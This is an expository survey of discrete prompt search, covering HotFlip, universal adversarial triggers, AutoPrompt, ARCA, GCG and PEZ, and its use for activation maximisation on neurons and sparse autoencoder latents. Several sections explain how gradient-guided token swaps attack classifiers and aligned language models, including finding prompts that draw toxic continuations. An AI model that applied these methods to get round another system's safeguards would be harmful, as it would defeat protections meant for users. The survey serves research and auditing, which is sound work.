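# Discrete prompt search: from adversarial attacks on language models to activation-maximising prompts

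## Prompts, activations and the search for an input

Discrete prompt search is a family of methods for finding a text that makes a language model do something chosen in advance. A researcher chooses how to score progress towards that goal, and a program tries one text after another, keeping the changes that raise the score. The search is discrete because text consists of separate symbols with nothing halfway between them. The program has to swap one symbol for another and cannot adjust it by a small amount, as it could the brightness of a pixel.

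Two questions take this form. The first is which prompt makes the model produce a given text. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) studied this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They searched for French prompts that the model would continue in English and found "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 completed with "is of the poor". The second question is which prompt makes a chosen quantity inside the model as large as possible. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied this for single neurons in Pythia-12B, an open model, in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. They found one neuron that responds to "for example", "i.e." and the typing error "exmaple".

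Thompson and colleagues extended greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for attacking a model's outputs, into evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which looks for readable prompts that activate a feature. They describe the two tasks as differing mainly in their target, which is the model's output for GCG and its internal activations for EPO.

### How a language model processes a prompt

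A language model splits text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each input token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the embeddings as a matrix with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary V.

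In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to add information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network to add a transformed version of what is already at that position. Because the layers only add to this vector, researchers call it the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with typical dimensions of 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

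Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position's vector can depend on the entire prompt. After the final layer, the model multiplies that vector by another matrix, the unembedding, to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

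The same probabilities give a rough measure of fluency, or how natural a text is. A text's cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and its perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. If the model gave each token a probability of one in forty, the cross-entropy would be about 3.7 and the perplexity 40. Thompson and colleagues measured a mean cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, on 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection. They count a 12-token prompt with a cross-entropy below 6 as within the normal range.

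### Neurons, directions and latents

An activation is any number or vector that a model computes internally during a forward pass. A feature is the internal quantity a researcher chooses to study. In work on prompt search, it is usually a neuron, a direction or a sparse autoencoder latent.

Neurons are part of the feed-forward networks. Each network multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number. Each output is the activation of one neuron. The network then multiplies a fixed vector for each neuron by that neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Neurons are easy to locate but often hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things.

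A direction is a vector v in the same space as the activations. A prompt activates v to the extent that the model's activation points along it. The dot product of the two vectors measures this but also grows with the length of the activation vector, while the cosine of the angle between them ignores length. Any vector can be a target. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of directions that researchers want to understand, including the weights of a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) and the changes that further training makes to a model's weights.

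Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way of obtaining directions in bulk. An SAE is a second, much smaller network that takes an activation x, encodes it as a long list of numbers, and rebuilds x from that list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are learned weights, σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The list f(x) is far longer than x, but only a few of its entries are active for any one input. Each entry corresponds to one column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call these learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the concepts that the model may represent. Their release covers Google's Gemma 2 models with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, which has made it a common testbed. In their SAEs,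 a latent stays at exactly zero until its input passes a learned threshold. A search that scores only the latent's output therefore gets zero for every prompt below the threshold, however close the prompt comes to reaching it.

### Gradients, access and attacks

After a forward pass, a program can work backwards through the same computation to find how sensitive the score is to each number in every input embedding. These sensitivities form the gradient, and one backward pass computes them for all positions in the prompt. The gradient gives a first-order prediction of how the score will change. This prediction is accurate for very small changes to an embedding, but it can be inaccurate when a token is replaced, because that changes the embedding by a large amount.

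A backward pass requires access to the model's weights. In security terms this is white-box access, although definitions vary. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the term for attackers with full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and uses black-box for those with little or no knowledge, who may only be able to send queries. Under these definitions, someone who has downloaded an open model without its training data is a gray-box attacker. Papers on prompt search use white-box more loosely, to mean that a researcher can run the model, inspect its activations and compute gradients, which is all the access the search needs.

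An adversarial attack on a language model is a search for a prompt that produces an output the developer did not intend. The idea comes from classifiers, where the attacker usually starts from a real example, such as a photograph, and alters it so slightly that people do not notice. Prompt attacks often drop that restriction, and the text they find need not resemble anything a person would write. The searcher need not be hostile either. Jones and colleagues describe their work as auditing, in which a developer looks for failures before release, but the mathematics is the same. A prompt that drives a particular neuron to a record activation is a measurement rather than a failure, because no developer specifies how active that neuron should be.

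### The search problem and its size

All these tasks come down to choosing n tokens from a vocabulary V so as to maximise a score f:

t* = argmax f(t), over all t in V^n

Only the score changes from one task to another.

| Target | Score f(t) |
|---|---|
| A given reply | Log-probability of the reply after the prompt t |
| A given next token | Its logit minus the highest logit of any other token |
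| A neuron or SAE latent | Its activation |
| A direction v | Dot product or cosine between v and the residual stream |

For internal targets, the researcher must also choose the token at which to measure the activation. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the value at the last token of the prompt, while De Schamphelaere and colleagues use the highest value at any token. Instead of maximising a score, many papers minimise a loss, which is the score with its sign reversed.

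The score has to capture what the researcher wants, because the search will exploit whatever the score leaves out. When Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that make "dog" the most likely next token, the program often just repeated the word, so they had to reject every prompt containing the letters "dog". The search then found prompts such as "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", for which "dog" is the most likely next token.

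A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^12, or about 2.4 × 10^56, different 12-token prompts, and scoring each one takes a forward pass. Thompson and colleagues ran searches on Pythia-12B that each tested about 77,000 prompts in some 200 seconds on a single graphics card, or nearly 400 a second. At that speed, scoring every 12-token prompt would take around 2 × 10^46 years.

Far fewer prompts differ from the current one in a single token. Each of the 12 positions has 49,999 alternatives, so there are about 600,000 such prompts, and testing them all at the same speed would take less than half an hour. That is feasible but slow for one step of a search that may need hundreds, and a good guess about which replacements to try makes the step much faster. Most methods therefore change one token at a time.

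A search that moves this way can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no single allowed edit improves even though better prompts exist. One simple cause is a word that spans two tokens. Replacing either token alone leaves a broken word and a lower score, so the search never reaches the prompt in which both have changed.

### Changing the input and changing the activation

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes a chosen feature as active as possible. Some papers call it dreaming or feature visualisation, a name from research on image models. It is easy to confuse with other practices that involve the same features.

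One of these is corpus search. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and keeps the passages that activate the feature most, known as maximally activating dataset examples. Nothing is optimised, and the result can only be as good as the corpus. A single scan can serve thousands of features, while a prompt search starts afresh for each, so corpus search is more efficient for many features and prompt search for only a few. Cardoso and colleagues add that if a concept occurs in the corpus mostly in one language, the researcher cannot tell from the top passages whether the feature responds to the concept or to the language. A prompt search can build prompts that separate the two.

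Editing activations changes the model's internal state instead of the prompt. Researchers usually do this by adding a steering vector to the activations while the model runs. They often compute the vector as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Steering can alter traits such as honesty or the tendency to refuse requests without changing the weights, though *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of steering varies considerably between concepts, prompt templates and layers.

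*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering a model almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Prompts form a countable set, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the activations off one of these points, and the probability of landing exactly on another is zero. The proof also covers non-random steering vectors computed from the model's own activations.

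Their experiments on three small models used SipIt, an existing algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token at the first position until one matches, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. Because it confirms each token before moving on, recovering 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 600,000 tests. A search for the highest activation has no such confirmation along the way. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

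The theorem concerns only exact equality. It does not rule out a prompt whose activations come close to the steered ones, a question that Mishra and colleagues leave for later work, or a prompt that produces the same visible behaviour through different activations. Activation maximisation is also less demanding than the task they proved impossible, because it only involves searching for the prompt whose activation points most strongly along a direction. Any state found this way is one the model can reach from ordinary text, which may not be true of a steered state.

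Researchers can also ask a language model to describe an activation in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used the model's internals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a natural language autoencoder developed at Anthropic. One model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction.

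Such descriptions are easy to read but hard to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs sometimes contain falsehoods, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training goal causes the problem, because a description can carry enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The Anthropic team has some contrary evidence. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of a model composing a couplet and steered the model with the resulting difference, the rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

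The first check is simpler for an activating prompt, because anyone who has the model can run the prompt and see how active the feature becomes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues stress this advantage for the example texts that their trained generator writes. Someone must then judge which property of the prompt the feature is responding to.

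## Why gradient methods for images did not carry over to text

Activation maximisation began with image models, where the search is much easier. An image is a grid of numbers, and a program can change any of them slightly and still have an image. At each step it computes how the score f would respond to every pixel value in the image x, and then moves all the values a little way in the direction that raises the score:

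x ← x + η ∇f(x)

Here η is a small step size, and the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers used this procedure, called gradient ascent, both to attack image classifiers and to find out what the classifiers had learned.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradient ascent to picture what a classifier had learned about a category. They credit the idea to a 2009 technical report by Erhan and colleagues. Starting from a blank image, they looked for the image I that maximises

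S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the classifier's score for category c and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the score before the softmax because a program can also raise a category's probability by making the other categories less likely.

In the same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used gradients to attack image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a photograph x that the classifier labelled correctly and looked for a small change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l. They minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where c sets the weight on keeping the change small. Changes too slight to notice made AlexNet, an early image classifier, label a varied set of photographs as ostriches.

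A single gradient step is often enough to make a classifier mislabel an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, in which the attacker adds ε to each pixel value whose increase would raise the classifier's error and subtracts ε from the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the attack works because many tiny changes add up. If a neuron multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m, the attack can raise its activation by εmn. An image of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each has n = 196,608. If ε is 1/255 of the range from black to white, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the attack adds as much to the activation as moving about 771 pixel values with average-sized weights all the way from black to white.

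The same effect spoils activation maximisation. Following the gradient without restriction usually produces a pattern that activates the neuron strongly but looks like noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognise but that classifiers assigned to familiar categories with over 99% confidence. Some contained a trace of the category, such as the orange of a starfish against the blue of water. The features that distinguish a starfish from other categories were enough for the classifier, so the search did not add the rest of the animal.

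Researchers therefore added regularisers, which are penalties or constraints that keep an image similar to a photograph. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted it to make a classifier label it "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs. The readable pictures could expose a classifier's mistakes. Their images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

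*Feature Visualization* (2017) arranges the remedies by strength. Weak ones penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest use a second model trained on real images. They give the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear whether a detail came from that model or the model under study. Without a regulariser the search yields adversarial examples, and with the strictest one it amounts to picking images from a dataset.

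### What lies between two tokens

Tokens cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, but their embeddings are continuous, and the layers above them accept any vector of the right length. A program can therefore run gradient ascent on the embeddings themselves, without requiring them to match tokens in the vocabulary. Optimising these free embeddings, also known as soft prompts, is the closest equivalent to adjusting pixels. However, the resulting vectors do not correspond to any tokens, so they do not give the researcher a text.

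The usual remedy is projection, which replaces each vector by the nearest token embedding. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, that the prompt is one token long, and that the score of a point (x, y) is

f(x, y) = 10 − (x − 2)² − 9(y − 1)²

Gradient ascent leads to (2, 1), where the score is 10. The vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (2, 1) | Score |
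|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (2, 2) | 1.00 | 1 |
| salt | (4, 1) | 2.00 | 6 |
| rain | (0, 0) | 2.24 | −3 |

Projection selects "tea", which scores 1, although "salt" scores 6. The score falls nine times as fast along the second dimension as along the first, but the distance weights both equally. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and nothing in its training makes the distance between two embeddings match the difference in their effects on any particular neuron.

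The optimised vectors can also be far from every token. When Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) optimised free embeddings in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, the average cosine between a result and its closest real word was 0.24, an angle of about 76 degrees. The optimisation itself is not necessarily the problem. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reports experiments on single neurons in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. When the input was one free embedding between BERT's start and end markers, the neuron's activation reliably converged within 5,000 steps.

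In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) placed 20 free embeddings after an English request and optimised them so that the model's activations matched those produced by a steering vector for German. In the best setting, the model then answered 29 of 30 requests in German. After Akar replaced each embedding with that of its nearest token, the model answered none in German.

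### Mixtures of tokens and the Gumbel-softmax

Another approach assigns a weight π_i to every token i at each position and gives the model the weighted average of all the token embeddings. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. If a single weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the average is a real token's embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust the weights smoothly, and at the end the program takes the token with the largest weight at each position.

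The weights need not concentrate on one token, though. In the example above, an equal mixture of "tea", "salt" and "rain" gives the point (2, 1), so the highest-scoring mixture assigns each token a weight of one third.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offered a way round this. They designed it for training networks that make discrete choices internally, and others later applied it to prompts. The program adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights and divides by a temperature τ before applying the softmax:

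y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

g_i = −log(−log u_i), with u_i drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

The model receives the mixture given by y instead of π. The noise is Gumbel noise, which gives token i the largest share of y with probability exactly π_i. The lower the temperature τ, the larger that token's share. Without the noise, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay the same at τ = 1 and become roughly 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001 at τ = 0.1.

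At a low temperature, the equal mixture in the example loses its advantage. Each random draw is close to one of the three tokens, so the average score is about 1.3 instead of 10, and moving weight to "salt" raises it. Low temperatures also make the gradient vary widely between draws. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and gradually lower it, which they call annealing. This lets the program blend many tokens early on, before it has to choose one.

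### Projection at every step

A program can also project during the search, so that it always measures the score at real tokens. The simplest version takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest token. If the step is too short to end nearer to another token, the program returns to the token it started from and repeats the same step indefinitely. In the example, the search gets stuck at "tea" with a step size of 0.1, because the step leads to (2, 0.2) and "tea" is still the nearest token to that point.

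Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with a method called PEZ, which keeps a continuous copy P of the prompt alongside the projected version P′. Each step has three parts:

1. Project the copy to the nearest tokens: P′ = Proj(P).
2. Compute the gradient of the score at those tokens: g = ∇f(P′).
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous copy: P ← P + γg, where γ is the step size.

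Small steps now accumulate in P until it is nearer to another token. Starting from "tea" with γ = 0.1, P moves to (2, 0.2), then to (2, −1.6), where the nearest token is "rain", and then to (2.4, 0.2), where the nearest is "salt". PEZ has found the best token, "salt", in three steps. If it continues, it circles among all three tokens, so in this example the program would have to record the best one it visits. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on networks whose weights may take only a few values, where optimisers that keep continuous weights in the background had already replaced ones that round after every step.

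They tested PEZ on tasks rather than on neurons. In one, GPT-2 Large classified the sentiment of sentences with 80.8% accuracy using only a fixed template, 88.1% using a PEZ prompt and 93.4% using free embeddings. An earlier method that projects after each step did about as well as PEZ, at 88.3%, although PEZ prompts transferred better to most of the larger models tested. On a news classification task with four training examples per category, accuracy was 74.2% with PEZ and 79.9% with free embeddings. Restricting the search to real tokens therefore lowered accuracy by between five and six percentage points on both tasks.

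Wen and colleagues' image experiments come closer to activation maximisation. CLIP is a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space, and PEZ searched for a caption whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to a given picture's vector. Activating a direction uses the same kind of score. Wen and colleagues then gave the captions to an image generator and compared its pictures with the originals. On one dataset, the pictures from eight-token captions had a similarity of 0.697 to the originals, compared with 0.707 for a tool that used about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of keywords. The captions mixed informative words such as "milkyway" and "campfire" with gibberish.

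### Early attempts on text neurons

Poerner and colleagues had tried most of these substitutes on neurons five years before PEZ. Their model, Imaginet, was small by later standards and was trained on about 566,000 image captions. Its two recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, shared a layer of word embeddings. One network predicted the next word of a caption, and the other predicted visual features of the scene the caption described.

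The researchers picked 160 target neurons at random from the networks' output layers and looked for a short phrase to activate each one. They compared corpus search with four kinds of gradient ascent: on free embeddings, on unrestricted word weights, on softmax weights and on Gumbel-softmax weights. For a fair comparison, they converted every result to real words before measuring the activation. Only Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search, by a clear margin in both networks. It also did best on groups of neurons in the hidden layers, which they targeted because a single hidden neuron reaches its maximum too easily to separate the methods.

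For one neuron in the visual network, the best phrase in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The Gumbel-softmax found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with an activation of 64.5. The optimised phrases for this network rarely contained words such as "a" or "and", which were common in the corpus phrases. Poerner and colleagues concluded that the visual network mostly ignored such words. Corpus search could not have shown this, because real captions always include them. In the language network, the best corpus phrase for the "race" neuron was "finish line at a horse". The optimised phrase included both "horseback" and "motocycles" (a spelling from the model's dictionary), which revealed that the neuron also responded to motorcycle racing.

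The method succeeded, but on fairly easy targets. Half of the main test used the language network's output neurons, which are its scores for the next word, so there the method was maximising outputs as an attack does. The phrases were also only a few words long, and the researchers judged them mainly by activation and did not require them to be readable.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same technique to BERT, a much more complex transformer. For each neuron, they first searched a corpus for the ten sentences that activated it most. They started from one of these and let the Gumbel-softmax change anything from one word to the whole sentence, keeping only BERT's start and end markers fixed. Because the starting sentence already activated the neuron strongly, they expected the search to reach an even higher activation.

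In one run, gradient optimisation raised a neuron's activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, an increase of 31%, but turned the sentence into gibberish. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with, and success became rarer as more words had to be changed. Bäuerle and Wexler give no overall success rate, but they describe the results as very unpredictable and conclude that the approach was not working.

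To find out why, they reduced the problem to a single word, which made success more likely but not certain. They could then try every token in the vocabulary at that position and compare the best one with the search's choice. In one case the best token was "hands". The annealing had given it a very low weight early on, when the model was receiving a blend of many tokens, and the weight did not recover as the temperature fell. The search ended with a choice between three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much.

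Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, none of which were among its thirty most activating tokens. Gradient ascent relies on the score rising as the search approaches a good answer. For a neuron this specific, the scores at surrounding points give little sign that a good token is close.

A further experiment suggests that the method itself was not broken. Bäuerle and Wexler recorded the activations of an entire layer for a known sentence, then used the same method to recover the sentence from a random starting point. This worked comparatively well, especially for early layers. The method may have done better here because a whole layer provides far more information about each word than a single neuron does.

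Thompson and colleagues describe these attempts as moderately successful on smaller models and unsuccessful on BERT. They attribute the difficulty to the gap between the continuous optimum and the nearest real tokens. Meanwhile, they note, research on adversarial attacks and automatic prompt design had steadily improved prompt optimisation for language models, and greedy coordinate gradient was consistently succeeding by searching over tokens directly. Bäuerle and Wexler had seen a hint of this advantage when they tried every token at one position and found "hands", which the relaxation had missed. To avoid trying every token at every position, the attack methods use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on the actual tokens to choose between them.

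## Using gradients to choose token swaps

The attack methods shortlist replacement tokens by using the gradient at the current prompt to estimate how much each swap would change the score.

### Deriving the estimate

A model finds a token's embedding by looking up a row of the embedding matrix E. This lookup has no gradient, because a row number cannot change by a small amount. As Cardoso and colleagues explain, multiplying a suitable vector by E gives the same result and does have a gradient. The vector is called one-hot. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for each of the others. If x is the one-hot vector for token i, the embedding is

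e_i = xE

Let ∇f be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at this position. By the chain rule, the score's sensitivity to the entry for token v is

∂f/∂x_v = e_v · ∇f

Replacing token i with token v changes the entry for i from 1 to 0 and the entry for v from 0 to 1. If the sensitivities stayed constant during this change, the score would gain the sensitivity for v and lose the sensitivity for i:

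f(e_v) − f(e_i) ≈ e_v · ∇f − e_i · ∇f = (e_v − e_i) · ∇f

This is the gradient estimate, the first-order Taylor expansion of the score around e_i with every other token in the prompt held fixed.

One forward and one backward pass give the program ∇f at every position, and each estimate then needs only a dot product. In the earlier example of a 12-token prompt, the program can estimate all of the roughly 600,000 single-token swaps this way. Within one position, e_i · ∇f is the same for every candidate, so the program can rank the vocabulary by e_v · ∇f alone. It needs the full difference, (e_v − e_i) · ∇f, to compare swaps at different positions.

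*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the formula outside prompt search. It applies the formula to a reward model, a network that scores replies during training, to estimate how much each token of a reply contributed to the reward. Measuring the contributions directly takes one forward pass per token, while the estimate takes one backward pass for the whole reply.

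### When the estimate picks the wrong token

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from one embedding to the other. A small example shows what can happen when it does not. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, that the score is f(x, y) = xy, and that the current token is at (1, 1), where the score is 1. The gradient of xy is (y, x), which is (1, 1) at this point. The vocabulary has two other tokens:

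| Candidate | Step from (1, 1) | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | (2, −1) | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| B = (1.5, 1.4) | (0.5, 0.4) | +0.9 | +1.1 |

A has the higher estimate, but choosing it would lower the score from 1 to 0, while choosing B would raise it to 2.1. For a step (a, b), the true change is a + b + ab, but the estimate leaves out ab. That term is 0.2 for B but −2 for A, which turns A's predicted gain into a loss.

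Running the model on both candidates would reveal the mistake. Testing a shortlist this way catches tokens that the estimate overrates, such as A, but cannot recover good tokens that the estimate ranks too low to make the shortlist. Both errors occur in practice, and Cardoso and colleagues found the estimate noisy for sparse autoencoder latents.

### HotFlip: changing single characters

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate as a way of attacking text classifiers. Their main target was a classifier that read news stories one character at a time, so the units to be swapped were letters and other characters. They wanted the classifier to mislabel a story, so the quantity to maximise was J, its loss on the correct label. For each position, they estimated the effect of changing character a to character b as

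∂J/∂x^(b) − ∂J/∂x^(a)

and looked for the position and character with the largest difference. This is the gradient estimate written in terms of one-hot entries.

One change is often too few to fool a classifier, so the attack uses a beam search. The program keeps several partly edited versions of the text, extends each with promising changes, and retains the best. It recomputes the gradient after every change and ranks each version by the sum of the estimated effects of its changes. For r changes and a beam of b versions, this takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible change at each stage would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text times the size of the alphabet, which is 14,000 for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

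HotFlip saves computation by relying on the estimates. It runs the model to get the next gradient, but it does not compare the true losses of candidate changes before choosing one. In the example above, a greedy version of the search would move to A.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on AG's News, a collection of stories in four categories. They trained the classifier on 120,000 stories and attacked a tenth of the 7,600 test stories. The program could alter up to 10% of a story's characters, but it could not turn one known word into another, because that might have changed the meaning. With a beam width of 10, it made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. When 50% confidence was enough, it altered an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one story about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP"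 switched the classifier's label from World to Sci/Tech. The changes affected people much less. Crowd workers who sorted the stories had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions.

Swapping whole words was less effective. When attacking a film review classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word. With one or two swaps, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

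### Triggers that work on any input

HotFlip alters one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of tokens that would produce a chosen wrong prediction when placed before any input. The original text stays intact, so the added tokens do not have to preserve its meaning.

The search starts from a neutral sequence such as "the the the". At each step the program adds the sequence to a batch of inputs and computes the average gradient of the loss L for the wanted prediction. It then ranks replacements for the token at each position by

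(e_v − e_i) · ∇L

with the lowest values first, since here the aim is to reduce a loss. Averaging over the batch favours tokens that help on many inputs over tokens that help greatly on one.

Wallace and colleagues also began to test the candidates. At each position, the program measures the actual loss on the batch with each of the top k tokens (20, for example) in place. They report that this greatly improved the results. For classifiers, keeping more than one sequence in the beam added little or nothing, which suggests the improvement came mainly from testing several candidates. They also tried taking a small gradient step and projecting to the nearest token, but that converged more slowly.

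In one experiment, they attacked a sentiment classifier for film reviews. They excluded words that express sentiment, because adding a word such as "awful" would be an uninteresting way to make a review look negative. The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed at the front. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

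Some triggers also revealed what a model had learned. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, adding "nobody" to the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction. The model had learned this association from the way people wrote the examples, and the search exposed it without anyone having to guess the word.

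### AutoPrompt: looking for correct answers

The same search can also find prompts that produce correct predictions. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) used it to find out what masked language models have learned. These models, which include BERT and RoBERTa, predict a missing word in a text. Researchers had been testing them with hand-written sentences such as "Obama was born in ___", but a model might answer wrongly only because the sentence was badly phrased. Shin and colleagues therefore searched for the wording that made the correct answers most probable.

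Each prompt consists of an input, several trigger tokens and a blank. The triggers are the same for every input in a task. To update one of them, the program goes through two stages:

1. It ranks the vocabulary by e_v · ∇ log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the correct answer, and shortlists the top k tokens.
2. It runs the model with each shortlisted token in place and keeps the one that gives the correct answers the highest probability.

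Computing the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, because its dot products need only as many multiplications as the model uses to convert a vector into logits. Testing the shortlist takes k more forward passes. Shin and colleagues drew up the shortlist on one batch of examples and tested it on another, so a token had to help on examples that were not used to select it. The program chooses the position before it compares candidates. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction when they developed GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

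The main test was LAMA, a benchmark of facts grouped by relation, such as a person's place of birth. For each of 41 relations, Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts from outside the test set and searched for five or seven trigger tokens. They excluded proper nouns and the answers in the training facts from the triggers, so that the search could not write common answers into the prompt. With the resulting prompts, BERT's first choice was correct for 43.3% of the test facts, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts and 34.1% for the best single prompts earlier researchers had found through text mining and paraphrasing. The new prompts were hard to read. For example, the prompt for the kind of music someone plays was the person's name followed by "fireplacemade antique son alto".

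Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than previously estimated. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the scores were harder to interpret. The training facts contained regularities that carried over to the test, even though knowing one person's birthplace should not help to predict another's. A simple word-counting classifier, fitted to those facts without any language model, answered 24.6% of the test correctly. It had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Zhong and colleagues then replaced BERT's input embeddings with random ones, which should have removed most of its information about particular words. AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. Part of its advantage over hand-written prompts may therefore come from regularities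 that the search picked up from the training facts.

Their results also show that the search can miss prompts that people find easily. On the two relations between countries and their capitals, hand-written prompts scored 68% and AutoPrompt scored 58%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few wordings work well for these relations and that a search starting elsewhere is unlikely to reach them. Bäuerle and Wexler had run into much the same problem with the neuron that responded to "for".

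### ARCA: averaging over several tokens

In the audit that produced the French prompts with English continuations, Jones and colleagues did not specify which English text GPT-2 should write. Their algorithm, autoregressive randomised coordinate ascent (ARCA), searched for the prompt x and the output o together by maximising

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here φ measures the desired property, such as a French prompt with an English output, and λ sets the weight on how likely the model is to produce that output. ARCA works through the prompt and the output one position at a time. At each position it ranks the vocabulary by a fast approximate score, computes the exact score for the top candidates, and keeps the best.

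The usual gradient estimate is unsuitable for output tokens because it leaves out how probable the token itself is after the preceding text. It measures only how the token affects the probability of later tokens, so for the last output token the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero. ARCA, the method Jones and colleagues developed, solves this by splitting the score into two parts. It computes the exact probability of every possible token at the position with one forward pass, and uses the gradient to estimate only the rest of the score. In a search for harmless prompts with toxic continuations, ARCA reliably found examples, while AutoPrompt found none.

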